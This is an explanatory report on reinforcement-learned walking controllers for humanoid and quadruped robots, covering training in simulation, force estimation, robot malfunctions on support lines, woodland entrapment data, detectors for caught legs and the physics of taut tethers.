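# How Reinforcement-Learned Walking Controllers Behave Under Pushes, Tethers, Snags and Unfamiliar Ground

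## How a learned walking controller works and what it cannot see

The controller of a legged robot, whether a two-legged humanoid or a four-legged quadruped, is the program that sets the effort of every leg motor many times a second so that the robot stays upright and goes where its operator wants. For decades, engineers wrote these programs by hand from the equations of motion. Most new legged robots instead use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and receives a numerical score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network is called the policy.

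Learned walking controllers work well enough to be used in commercial robots. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, July 2026), a review, describes quadruped walking as reliable across many environments. Walking on two legs remains harder because a biped must actively balance all the time. Entry-level quadrupeds cost about $2,700 in 2025, and entry-level humanoids about $4,900. The review also lists verifying and certifying these policies as an open problem, because robots can now do far more than anyone can formally guarantee.

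### One control step

*Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete training and deployment system for the Booster T1 humanoid, and the system's design is typical. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 47 numbers, none of them from a camera. Three are the velocity command: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Two come from a clock that sets the rhythm of the steps. Six give the direction of gravity and the rotation of the body, 24 give the angles and speeds of the twelve leg joints, and the last twelve are the policy's previous output. The gravity, rotation and joint readings make up the robot's proprioception, its sensing of its own body.

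Out come twelve numbers, one per joint. Added to a default standing posture, they give a target angle for each joint. The policy does not set motor torque directly. A much simpler and faster loop, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, does that with one line of arithmetic:

τ = Kp · (target − q) − Kd · v

Here τ is the torque, q is the joint's current angle and v is its current speed. Kp and Kd are fixed numbers called gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that resists fast motion.

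The Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research, stands 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, according to *Thor* (2025). In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), the G1's policy runs at 50 Hz and its PD loop at 500 Hz, so the loop updates the torque ten times for each new target. The knee gains are Kp = 300 and Kd = 6. A knee at rest 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target therefore gets 30 newton-metres of torque, or 18 if it is already moving towards the target at 2 radians per second.

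The formula responds to the gap between target and actual angle, whatever its cause, so it doesn't distinguish a blocked leg from one that needs more time to reach its target. If a vine holds the knee 0.3 radians short, the loop commands 90 newton-metres, up to the motor's limit, until the policy moves the target.

### Training in simulation

Learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of trial steps. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) points out that this would take months of continuous operation on a real biped, with falls, wear and a person standing by to pick the machine up. Nearly everyone therefore trains in a physics simulator, which can run thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics card. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained humanoids this way on a single card in 15 minutes (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in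 15 Minutes*, 2025).

The score, or reward, mostly measures how closely the robot follows the velocity command. In Booster Gym the forward-speed term is exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)²/σ), where σ sets how strict the term is. The term equals 1 when the two speeds match and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. Penalties discourage tilting the body or holding it at the wrong height, high torque, slipping feet, collisions between body parts, and large changes in the controller's output from one control step to the next. The full reward has more than twenty terms, though Seo and colleagues got sturdy walking with fewer than ten.

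Each attempt, or episode, lasts 30 simulated seconds in Booster Gym. It ends early if the body drops too low or moves too fast, and the robot then loses all the reward it could still have collected. Seo and colleagues end the episode when any part of the robot except the feet touches the ground. Ending episodes early is an efficient way to teach a network not to fall, but it leaves very little in the training data about what happens after control is lost. *HumanX* (2026), a system for teaching humanoids ball games and lifting, addresses this by letting some episodes run past the usual cut-off, because a real robot cannot be reset mid-stumble.

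Domain randomization means training a policy across many simulated worlds with randomly drawn physical values, such as friction, body mass and motor delay. A policy that walks in all of them is more likely to walk on the real robot, whose exact values nobody knows. However, the method can vary only what the simulator already contains. Most set-ups add random pushes, usually as a sudden change in the body's velocity. Seo and colleagues apply these pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in their harder version.

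After training, the controller's weights normally stay fixed and no reward is computed, so a robot straining against a taut leash is neither rewarded nor penalised for it. Its behaviour on the leash is a by-product of what earned reward in simulation.

### Outside forces without a force sensor

Most policies receive no measurement of outside force. In Booster Gym, the size and direction of each simulated push go only to the critic, a second network that helps with training and never runs on the robot. Force sensors exist for the feet and touch-sensitive skin for the rest of the body, but Frey and colleagues note that the skin wears out and is hard to integrate, so contact at a shin or waist usually goes unmeasured. The policy has to infer a pull on the body from how the body moves.

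*HumanX* sets out why this can work at all. Motor torque has to account for everything that happens at the joints, so whatever the robot's own motion leaves unexplained must come from outside:

outside torque = τ − (M · a + h)

M describes how mass is distributed over the limbs, a is the acceleration of the joints, and h combines gravity, friction and the effects of speed. The robot measures joint angles and speeds, and the PD formula supplies τ. The robot does not measure acceleration, so it needs at least two readings of joint speed at different times to estimate it. This is the basic reason to give a policy some memory.

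The ground pushing on the feet is also an outside force, so the equation gives only the combined effect of the ground and any rope, vine or human hand. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* that contact, terrain and motor behaviour can all confound the estimate, and that the same history can be consistent with more than one force.

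Some policies receive only the current sensor readings, while others receive a series of recent ones. Even the first kind usually has some information about the past, because its inputs usually include its previous output. Comparing a joint's commanded position with its actual position also gives information about load. The humanoid in *Blind Dexterity* (2026) could walk and withstand pushes using only joint readings and previous outputs, without the sensor for gravity and rotation. Removing the previous output made both its walking and its estimates of body motion much worse.

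A toy example in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows what real memory adds. The system's state is one number, x. At each step x becomes a·x + u, where u is the controller's action and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. If u is always zero, x grows without limit in both cases. A controller that uses only the present state, u = k·x, needs k between −2.1 and −0.1 to stabilize the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 to stabilize the second, so no single k works for both. Setting u to −0.21 times the previous x stabilizes both, and x shrinks by about 15% per step in the long run. This works because two steps without control multiply x by a², which is 1.21 whichever sign a has, so the previous x gives the right direction for the correction even when the controller doesn't know which system it is controlling.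 *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) makes the general point that the best policy for a randomized set of worlds will usually depend on history.

How much history a controller needs is a practical question. *Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Gurram, Uttam and Ohol, 2024) describes an influential early quadruped policy that took in two seconds of readings. Later work often finds that a short history gives most of the benefit. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a quadruped that has to walk with a dead motor gained most from the first past reading and little from any more. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a humanoid scored 78 with one reading and 99 with eight, with no further gain at sixteen, though results varied widely between runs. For *HWC-Loco* (2025), another humanoid controller, using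 ten readings instead of one raised the success rate only from 95.1% to 96.7%. A long history seems to help when the body itself may change, as in *LocoFormer* (2025), where one policy adapts to many different robots. None of these scores measures how well a controller handles a caught leg, so they are weak evidence that a short history is enough for that.

Nor does memory guarantee that the network learns to use it for forces. Wang, Yang and colleagues put steady forces of 60 to 80 newtons on simulated quadrupeds for 30 seconds. Their one-moment policy stayed up in 68.3% of runs on average, and a policy with 0.18 seconds of history in 68.7%. Under a forward or backward pull the history policy did far worse, 52% against 95%. A third policy had the same 0.18 seconds, but its training also graded it on naming the force in newtons, and it survived 94.6% of runs. Each figure comes from a single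 trained network, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, the large gain came with explicit teaching about force, and the extra readings alone brought almost nothing. (Engineers can also compute the force outside the policy, with a disturbance observer.)

### Six kinds of disturbance

The word "disturbance" covers events that do quite different things to the physics.

| Disturbance | Example | Effect on the physics |
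|---|---|---|
| Short impulse | A shove or a kick | Changes the body's velocity, then stops |
| Sustained force | A steady pull on the torso | Adds a force that lasts for many steps |
| Added mass | A load on the back | Adds weight and inertia |
| New constraint | A taut rope, a vine, a ladder rung | Forbids certain motions, with whatever force that takes |
| Loss of ground contact | A hoist lifting the robot | Removes the forces by which the legs move the body |
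| Changed ground | Sand, mud, bog | Changes the law that links foot motion to ground force |

An ordinary simulator handles impulses, steady forces and added mass by changing a number. A push that changes a G1's velocity by 0.5 m/s is an impulse of 17.5 newton-seconds, and a harder push has a larger impulse. Wang, Yang and colleagues sampled steady forces of 0 to 70 newtons in random directions and resampled them every 11 seconds. A load is slightly more complicated because it pulls harder when the robot accelerates upwards and shifts the body's balance, but simulators already have values for mass and centre of mass.

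Unlike a randomly drawn force, the force from a rope depends on what the robot does. A slack rope exerts no force, but a taut one pulls exactly as hard as it must to stop the robot going further, so it pulls back harder when the legs drive harder. Widening the range of random forces does not create this dependence. *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had to model the rope in the training simulation as a spring and damper attached to the body so that a humanoid could work while hanging from it. Snags add a problem of geometry. *ROOF* (2026) trains humanoids to stand up from beneath obstacles, and when a ladder rung hooked the robot's forearm, the robot either lifted the ladder with it or stalled. It had trained with only a single flat plate, and its joint readings contained no explicit description of where the rung was.

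The distinction is not absolute, because a soft elastic leash behaves much like a steady force. The quadruped of Wang, Yang and colleagues successfully followed such a leash after training only on randomly drawn forces and pushes. A stiff line or a hooked shin behaves much less like a steady force.

A walking policy learns its corrections with the robot's feet on the ground, where straightening a leg pushes the body up. When the robot hangs from a rope, straightening a leg moves the foot but doesn't change the path of the robot's centre of mass, which only gravity and the rope can alter. In HAFO's tests, a baseline policy responded to the ordinary swing of a suspended robot with emergency corrections suited to a stumble, and these set off violent oscillations.

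Simulating soft ground requires a different contact model. Standard simulators treat the ground as rigid, and randomization can vary its friction. Sand holds like a solid or flows like a fluid depending on the load, and *GM-Loco* (2026) argues that randomizing rigid contact cannot reproduce this behavior. *MILD* (2026) replaced the contact calculation with one that divides the sole of the foot into small elements, each of which compacts the material beneath it.

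In July 2026, Frey and colleagues listed feet tangled in vegetation and walking on deformable ground among the situations that current simulators could not yet handle. Their assessment is already somewhat dated for sand, since *GM-Loco*, published in September, reports humanoids walking, running and jumping on real granular terrain. Once a simulator includes rope or sand, training can randomize its stiffness like any other parameter. "Unmodeled" therefore always means absent from a particular policy's training.

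### Failure, and conditions outside training

Failures in this report include falls, violent joint motion and self-collision. A fall is contact between the ground and any part of the robot other than its feet, unless the operator commanded it. Violent joint motion means large, rapid changes in the joint targets that don't help the robot step. The penalty on changes in output is meant to suppress this behaviour. Self-collision is one part of the robot striking another.

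The fourth is a stall, in which the robot stays upright but does not move as commanded. *ForEnt* (Kirdwichai and Tarapore, 2026), a set of recordings of a quadruped getting stuck in English woodland, provides a usable threshold, which is a forward speed more than 0.3 m/s below the command for over 3 seconds. A person also checks the video to rule out intended stops and turns. *ForEnt* grades severity by how the robot can be recovered. At level 1 the operator frees it by remote control, at level 2 somebody has to lift it, and at level 3 the motors have shut down or something has broken.

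A situation is out-of-distribution when it lies outside the range that the policy met in training. A policy does not necessarily fail in such a situation. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues' real quadruped carried a load of about 83 newtons after training with forces of at most 70. A policy can also fall after a push well inside its training range. An unmodeled disturbance is a narrower idea, a kind of event that the simulation never contained, such as contact with a rope. A shove twice as hard as any in training is out-of-distribution, but it is not unmodeled because the simulation included shoves.

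In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) list the usual ways a humanoid leaves its training range, including changed loads, different terrain, sensor noise, delays and programming errors. They warn of silent failures. A standard policy network outputs a full set of joint targets for any input, with no indication that the input is unfamiliar.

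## What has gone wrong in use: hanging robots, caught legs and soft ground

### Two humanoids on support lines

In May and July 2025, two videos circulated of Unitree H1 humanoids thrashing while attached to a support line. The H1 is much larger than the G1. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* lists it as 1.8 m tall and 47 kg, with joint torque of up to 360 newton-metres, enough for a swinging limb to injure someone badly.

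The May video shows the robot on a cable, with two workers close by. It suddenly flails its limbs and nearly hits them. One worker pulls the crane back, and according to Boing Boing the robot stops moving once it hangs in the air. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, adds that the robot knocked over the computer controlling it and that only a complete power shutdown ended the episode. The setting is unclear. Boing Boing describes purported security-camera footage of a training session. Ngo's *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (2025) places the robot in a factory, and a YouTube channel cited by New Atlas thought Unitree was preparing a public demonstration.

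All the explanations for the May case are conjecture. The YouTube channel pointed out that the line was holding the robot by its head when it was switched on. That could have disturbed its balance and sense of orientation, causing the controller to make violent corrections against a fall that wasn't happening. New Atlas also raised the possibility that the workers had started a program that didn't run as they expected. The OECD entry gives badly tuned rebalancing software as the cause, but its text is AI-generated. Unitree had confirmed none of these explanations when New Atlas published its article, and it isn't clear that the robot was running a learned policy.

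If the robot stopped moving when its feet left the ground, hanging free did not trigger its outburst, which counts against the simplest version of the balance explanation. A taut line at the head, with the feet still able to push against the floor, would fit better. But someone may have cut the power just as the crane moved, in which case the timing is not evidence for either explanation.

The H1 in the July video belonged to REK, a company developing fights between humanoids that people pilot through virtual-reality headsets. The robot swings violently from its support frame until the whole frame crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the people beside it. Cix Liv of REK, who posted the clip, later blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." (A full-body policy controls the arms and waist as well as the legs.) This is much better evidence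 than strangers' guesses about the May video, because Liv knew what the team had run and was admitting a mistake. But Liv also asked people to make the clip go viral to pay for repairs, and Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified it.

Liv's explanation is plausible because a suspended humanoid in Dong and colleagues' HAFO tests also corrected violently for ordinary swinging. The falling frame also endangered people beyond the reach of the robot's limbs.

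Neither case appears to have led to a published technical investigation. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) covers the July incident, but it too is an AI-generated summary, and the OECD notes that such entries do not represent its official views.

A recording from inside the robot could separate the possible causes, because each would leave different traces.

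| Possible cause | What the recording would contain |
|---|---|
| The policy reacts to a fall that isn't happening | Joint targets swing in step with the gravity and rotation readings, and feeding those readings through the same network again gives the same targets |
| The wrong program, or one started too early | The start-up log names the program, and the joint targets follow a fixed sequence whatever the body does |
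| A faulty body sensor | The recorded direction of gravity disagrees with the video |
| A faulty motor or joint sensor | One joint departs from its target before the others do |
| A pilot's input | The commands change first |

Running the recorded readings through the network again reproduces its outputs, because a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input as long as any added randomness is off. If the policy has memory, the recording has to begin when the policy started running. All the recorded signals also need a common clock. None of this is unusual. Kirdwichai and Tarapore, for example, recorded joint angles, torques, body rotation, foot forces and battery current from a Unitree quadruped at 300 Hz, along with the operator's joystick input.

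Humanoids kept getting out of control in 2026, though the widely reported cases did not involve a support line. In February, a Unitree G1 kicked a man in the nose while getting up, after he had tried to stop it from tipping over. According to Futurism, Eren Chen, who claims to work for the rival manufacturer Booster Robotics, attributed the kick to Unitree training the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. In August, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing collapsed and rolled about on the floor while the exhibitor's staff tried and failed to bring it under control. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti described the incident in *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), citing a Chinese video report. A robot on its back has no feet on the ground either, so this case may be related to the July one, but a get-up routine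 that kept failing would look much the same.

### Sixty-nine entrapments in English woodland

The ForEnt woodland recordings are more useful than any of these clips because Kirdwichai and Tarapore logged every metre, including those where nothing went wrong. They drove a Unitree Go2, a quadruped whose body sits about 0.3 m off the ground, over 1,698 m at eight sites on Southampton Common. It walked with a learned trot at two strides per second and a top commanded speed of 1 m/s. The policy received no input from the camera and laser scanner on the robot's back, which only recorded data.

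The Go2 got stuck 69 times, or once every 25 m. The laser scans cover about 75 minutes, so it got stuck roughly once a minute.

- In 33 cases it tripped. A swinging leg hit something rigid, typically the raised edge of a fallen log.
- In 21 cases vegetation held a leg, most often at the knee. Many of the vines lay hidden under leaf litter.
- In 10 cases the body came to rest on a log or thick branch, which partly lifted the feet off the ground. This is a mild woodland version of hanging from a hoist.
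- In 5 cases the feet sank into loose or waterlogged soil and dragged when the robot tried to lift them.

Entrapment rates varied widely between sites, from none in 227 m at one to nine in 86 m at another. Kirdwichai and Tarapore wanted failures to study and concentrated on places likely to cause them, so the average of 25 m does not describe an ordinary walk in a wood. Their robot was also small. A larger quadruped such as Boston Dynamics' Spot has more clearance and more weight to push through undergrowth.

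The count depends on a fixed rule the operator followed. When the robot got stuck, the operator kept commanding it forward for about three seconds before trying to steer it free (severity level 1). If it was still stuck after 10 to 15 seconds, or had fallen, somebody lifted it onto flat ground nearby (level 2). A motor shutdown or breakage (level 3) ended the recording. The paper does not total the events by level, but at least three must have reached level 3, because three of the eight sites have a second recording and the operator restarted a site only after a level 3 failure. One of the first attempts at those three sites ended after 12 m.

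The count includes only events with more than three seconds of lost progress, so it omits an unknown number of snags from which the policy freed itself sooner. A policy that quickly frees itself from nine vines in ten could therefore have the same number of recorded entrapments as one that meets only a few vines.

The recordings also do not show that a learned policy gets stuck more often than a hand-written controller, since only one controller was used on the routes. An older experiment with a conventional controller provides some evidence on this.

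### Detecting a caught leg

In *Proprioception and reaction for walking among entanglements* (2023), Yim, Ren and colleagues developed a way to detect when something has caught a leg, using only the sensors a commercial quadruped already has. They tested it on Ghost Robotics' Spirit 40, running a conventional controller from an open-source package.

The method, a momentum-based observer, rests on the same torque balance as *HumanX*, but it tracks momentum and so does not need the acceleration of the joints:

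r = K · (p − p̂)

Here p is the leg's momentum, calculated from the measured joint angles and speeds, and p̂ is the momentum predicted if only the known torques and the current estimate r were acting on the leg. If a vine slows the leg, p differs from p̂, and r changes until it accounts for the difference. So r follows the outside torque with a delay of about 1/K. Yim and colleagues set K to 25 per second, for a delay of about 0.04 seconds.

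The observer gives the total resistance at each joint, which is enough to trigger a reaction, but it cannot separate several contacts on one leg or locate them. A leg counts as stuck when the outside torque at the hip or knee exceeds 2 newton-metres during the swing, while the foot is in the air. Only torque that pushes the leg backwards counts, because an obstacle in front of the leg cannot push it forwards.

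Walking makes the measurement harder. At a trot, each standing leg carries about half the body's weight, and the estimate is still falling from that large value when the leg starts to swing. This hides a light tug from a vine. Yim and colleagues therefore reset the momentum estimate for the first 30 milliseconds of each swing, when the leg should be nearly at rest and carrying little load. They also ran the gait 50% slower than the package's default to give the robot time to react.

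A stuck leg folds upwards while pressing lightly forward, so the obstacle slides down the shin and off the foot. The leg then reaches forward at full height and lowers only once it is above its next foothold. If the contact comes too late in the swing, the leg folds at the start of the next one.

The first test used four bungee cords across the robot's path, 13 to 23 cm above the floor, with three trials per strategy.

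| Strategy | Trials completed | Cords cleared | Power when walking freely | Speed among the cords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default gait | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 87 W | 0 |
| High steps | 0 of 3 | 2 of 12 | 126 W | 0 |
| Knees pointing forwards | 0 of 3 | 6 of 12 | 94 W | 0 |
| Fold the leg on every step | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 | 170 W | 0.42 m/s |
| Fold the leg when it is stuck | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 | 87 W | 0.17 m/s |

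The default gait stopped at the first cord every time, then drew 133 W, 50% more than in free walking, without moving forward. A conventional controller can therefore get stuck as completely as a learned one, and the usual fix of lifting the feet higher helped very little. Folding the leg on every step needed no detector and was more than twice as fast among the cords. An operator who knows that the ground is full of vines might reasonably choose it and accept the doubled power consumption.

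The detector's advantage is that one setting works for different obstacles. It ignored a slack rope until the rope went taut, and it reacted at once to a rigid bar. In a second set of trials with a softer cord, a rope, a rigid beam and a mixture, the robot got through all 12 times. It also crossed a football net in two of four attempts, for a total of 14 out of 16. Outdoors, in vines about 8 cm deep, it covered 1.65 m before falling, compared with 0.33 m with the default controller. Yim and colleagues attribute the fall to the camera-based estimate of the robot's position. Each controller had only one short outdoor run, and they call the result preliminary.

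#### Why the detector failed in the woods

Kirdwichai and Tarapore ran the same observer on their woodland recordings. The observer detected entanglements while the robot kept a steady speed and posture, but its true positive rate across the whole dataset was 16.81%.

The 16.81% can't be a share of the 69 events or the 21 entanglements, because no whole number of either gives that figure. The unit must be something else, perhaps individual moments within the labelled intervals. If so, a detector that detected a vine promptly but stopped signalling while the leg stood on the ground would still score badly. The rate may also include trips and soft soil, which the observer was not built to find, and Kirdwichai and Tarapore report no false-alarm rate. The result is still poor for anyone hoping to add the detector to a learned policy, and the causes are fairly clear.

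First, the observer treats the torso as a steady platform. Yim and colleagues assumed that the robot moves at constant speed with its back level, and that the torso is far heavier than the legs. Under those assumptions, any unexplained torque in a leg must come from contact. On roots and logs, however, the torso lurches and exerts forces on the legs. The observer has no term for these forces, so they either register as an outside force or cancel a real one.

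Second, the observer requires a way to detect when each leg is swinging. A conventional gait fixes the share of each stride that a leg spends in the air and on the ground, but the learned trot does not. Kirdwichai and Tarapore therefore used the foot sensors and counted a leg as standing whenever the force exceeded 0.1 newtons. That is about the weight of a 10-gram object, so a foot brushing through leaf litter could plausibly be counted as standing.

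To make the observer less sensitive to standing forces, Kirdwichai and Tarapore lowered K from 25 to 5, but this also lengthened the delay from 0.04 to 0.2 seconds. At two strides per second, with each foot in the air for about half the stride, a swing lasts roughly 0.25 seconds. In that time, an estimate that starts from zero reaches only 71% of a steady torque. To cross the threshold of 2 newton-metres, a vine would have to exert a torque of 2.8 newton-metres for the entire swing, and a vine that catches the leg halfway through would have to pull harder.

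The steady-torso problem may be fixable. *Multi-Momentum Observer Contact Estimation for Bipedal Robots* (2024) runs several observers side by side, each of which assumes that a particular foot is fixed to the ground, so none of them needs a steady torso. In a simulation of a two-dimensional, two-legged walker with deliberately heavy legs, this method identified which feet were on the ground with 98.44% accuracy. Noise in the speed readings reduced the accuracy. Detecting which foot is on the ground is also easier than detecting a vine, and the assumption of a fixed foot doesn't really hold in a bog.

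### Training on the obstacles themselves

Engineers can put the obstacles into the training simulation instead of adding a detector. Zhu, Huang and colleagues did this in *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) for what they call tiny traps: thin horizontal bars, narrow pits and upright poles that a robot's camera tends to miss. Their Unitree A1 quadruped has to get past them by touch.

Zhu and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. In the first, it received the simulated contact force on every part of the robot, which a real A1 cannot measure, and learned to classify the type of trap as a side task. In the second, it had to estimate this information from proprioception alone. The team also replaced the velocity command with a goal position and a time limit.

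The simulated test put 1,000 robots on a 60 m runway with 10 bars, 50 poles and 10 pits. The full method got 93.4% of the robots to the end. A version trained on the same traps without information about contact forces got 81.9% there, so most of the ability did not depend on that information.

Adding the traps to the simulation was not enough on its own. Zhu and colleagues retrained two established methods, RMA and HIMLoco, on the same terrain with their usual rewards and velocity commands, and neither got a single robot to the end of the mixed runway. They concede that the unchanged settings may have put these methods at a disadvantage. But their own method's success rate also fell to zero when they replaced the goal with a command to walk forward at a set speed. The likely reason is that a robot has to step back to get past a bar, and a reward for matching a forward speed penalises every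 step back. A robot given several seconds to reach a goal has time to step back first. If that is right, the stalls on Southampton Common were partly due to the velocity command, as well as to the lack of vines in the simulation.

Zhu and colleagues ran 20 trials per test on the real A1, with bars 10 to 25 cm high, pits 10 to 30 cm wide and poles 1 to 13 cm thick. The robot drew its front legs back after touching a bar and lifted its hind legs over even when somebody had deliberately trapped them. It kicked its way out of pits and sidestepped poles. The full method again did best, but this time the version with a velocity command was not much worse. On the runway with only bars, which are about 2 m apart, the velocity version covered 3.8 m on average, so it typically passed one or two before it got stuck. That would count as a success in a short hardware trial, so the two results can both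 be right.

Learned contact estimates can also cause falls. In one variant, the policy received a yes-or-no signal for each collision. When the real robot stopped abruptly on flat ground and then moved backwards, this signal falsely indicated a trap. Reacting to the nonexistent obstacle could make the robot fall. Using graded force estimates instead reduced the problem.

The trained policy still struggled with rubber bands and other very stretchy obstacles. The simulation contained only rigid obstacles, although the policy coped with a real bar that flexed a little. This kind of training therefore seems well suited to the 33 trips in the woodland data, where legs hit logs, and much less suited to the 21 entanglements. Yim and colleagues' detector has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it handles stretchy cords well but needs a steady torso. Nobody has yet reported running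 either approach live on a learned policy in real undergrowth.

### Soft and uneven ground

Soft soil caused only 5 of the 69 entrapments, but the Go2 is in the 10 to 20 kg class of robots and has four feet to spread the load. A humanoid puts all its weight on one foot at every step.

In *ProNav*, Elnoor, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2023) describe the problems such ground causes, drawing on their work with Spot. On rock, the feet find no firm, flat surface and slip. In sand, mud or snow they sink, which makes the joint readings misleading, and the controller may overcorrect to steady the robot. In tall grass and bushes, the legs meet resistance and can become entangled. In their measurements, Spot drew more current on sand than on grass or concrete, and its knee forces fluctuated on rock. The robot was clearly more stable on some stretches of ground than on others that looked identical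 on camera.

Vision systems also misjudged ground by its appearance on Southampton Common. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested four versions of a system that learns from the robot's own progress which ground it can cross. They trained it on the first half of each recording and tested it on the second. The best-known version was right 84% of the time on one recording, but only 14% of the time on the recording with a waterlogged bog, where the other three scored between 11% and 20%. Guessing between two options would average 50%, so the systems had learned something that was wrong there. They marked the wet bog as safe because it looked like firm soil. A camera would have shown the Go2 many of the logs it tripped over, but it would not solve the problem of soft ground.

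Elnoor and colleagues' system monitors knee force, hip movement and battery current, and responds by switching Spot from a trot, with two feet on the ground, to slower or sturdier gaits with three. In dense vegetation this raised the success rate by up to 40% over methods that rely on cameras and laser scanners. These records contain few counts for particular surfaces. The woodland sites included rocky inclines, mud and a little sand, but no ice, and there is no separate count for slopes. The best recent result is on sand, which the humanoids in *GM-Loco* learned to run on once the simulation included it.

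### Races, demonstrations and missing counts

Robots run for far more hours in public competitions than in any laboratory. At the first Beijing humanoid half-marathon, in April 2025, six robots finished the 21.1 km course.

Six robots finished, but sources differ on how many entered. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives 20 teams, and China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) gives two dozen. Yang and Li (2026), in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*, write of nearly 20, and Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, counts 21 robots. The finishing rate was therefore between 25% and a little over 30%. The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and operators guided most of the robots the whole way. An unofficial entrant, a G1, fell at the start line, and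 its handlers had to help it up.

A year later more than 100 teams took part, and Flash, a robot built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. About 40% of the teams used autonomous navigation. The course included more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Yang and Li report a record completion rate but give no figure.

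The robots improved greatly, but how much less likely they became to fall is unknown. Completion rates would not settle this, because a robot can fall, get up with help and finish, or drop out with an overheated motor without ever losing its balance. Photographs from Xinhua show one robot falling during the 2026 race, another riding on a support vehicle, and engineers changing batteries by the road. The US radio station WYSU (2026) also reported a fall at the start line and a collision with a barrier. The robots had their own lanes, so the race tested long, fast running on prepared ground but hardly tested contact with people, ropes or vegetation. It is also unclear from the race reports which robots ran learned policies.

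The number of falls at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 is not known. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) counts 2,056 robots and 1,301 matches, but the public saw only a handful of clips. In one, from a practice run, a sprinting robot fails to slow down after the finish line, hits a padded wall, staggers backwards with rapid steps and falls in a shower of sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not confirm the video independently, though several camera angles suggest that it is real. The clip may show two separate failures. The robot didn't stop, which could be the fault of its navigation or its operator, and then it didn't recover from the impact, which concerns the walking controller. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026)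 groups such crashes with the thrashing seen at the events under "technical failures" and establishes no cause for any of them.

But in a 400 m race at the same Games, a Tien Kung humanoid tripped over a rival lying on the track, regained its balance within seconds and finished in 38.15 seconds (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?*). One crash and one recovery are not enough to estimate how often a running humanoid survives a trip. That would require counting every trip in the footage of all 1,301 matches, including those that had no consequences.

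Companies may well have such counts for their own robots, but they have little reason to publish them. A failure of Unitree's new H2-X in October 2026 became public because it happened on stage. The robot lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, and the company did not reply to questions, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

Academic records of failures are also incomplete. Kirdwichai and Tarapore compared their recordings with earlier field datasets, and none of the seven entries for legged robots labels failures. Researchers had typically collected the forest datasets to map trees or measure biomass, and the best route for that work is one where the robot never gets stuck.

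## Experiments with ropes, leashes and steady pulls

A tether is easier to study than a vine because an experimenter can choose where it attaches and measure how hard it pulls. Laboratories also routinely tether humanoids to gantries in case they fall, and some quadrupeds are meant to walk on a leash.

### What a taut rope does to a walking robot

When a walking robot reaches the end of a slack rope, the rope stretches and acts like a stiff spring that can pull but not push. Its stiffness k, in newtons per metre of stretch, is E · A / L, where E depends on the material, A is the cross-sectional area and L is the length, so a rope half as long is twice as stiff. *The dual-array RopeComb* (2026), a design study for a rope-driven launching machine, uses about 16,500 N/m for its line, so 10,000 N/m is a plausible round figure for a strong rope.

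Suppose that a 35 kg robot, the mass of a Unitree G1, walks at 1 m/s into the end of such a rope. If it behaves like a single solid mass and its legs add nothing during the catch, the rope has to absorb all of its kinetic energy. Setting ½ · m · v² equal to ½ · k · x² gives:

largest stretch: x = v · √(m/k) = 0.059 m

peak force: k · x = v · √(m · k) = 592 N

time to the peak: (π/2) · √(m/k) = 0.093 s

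The peak force is 1.7 times the robot's weight, and it arrives in under five control steps of a 50 Hz policy. A PD loop running at 500 Hz updates about 46 times in that time, but it only drives the joints toward the targets that the policy last set. By the peak, the rope has delivered an impulse of 35 newton-seconds, twice that of a training push that changes the robot's speed by 0.5 m/s. A perfectly springy rope would then pull the robot backwards with another 35 newton-seconds. The real peak would usually be lower, because a pull at the shoulder also turns the body and the joints yield slightly.

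Stretchy leashes produce a much lower peak force. At 500 N/m, the same robot meets a peak of only 132 N after 0.42 seconds, or about 20 control steps, although the leash stretches 26 cm. Tightening the line beforehand also helps. In the RopeComb simulations, this removed the sudden jump in force that occurred when the line started slack, where the peak was about 2.3 times the average.

A rope tied to something solid makes the commanded speed unreachable, but a policy trained to follow velocity commands may keep driving the robot's legs. The pull then grows until the feet slip, the robot tips over or the motors reach their limits.

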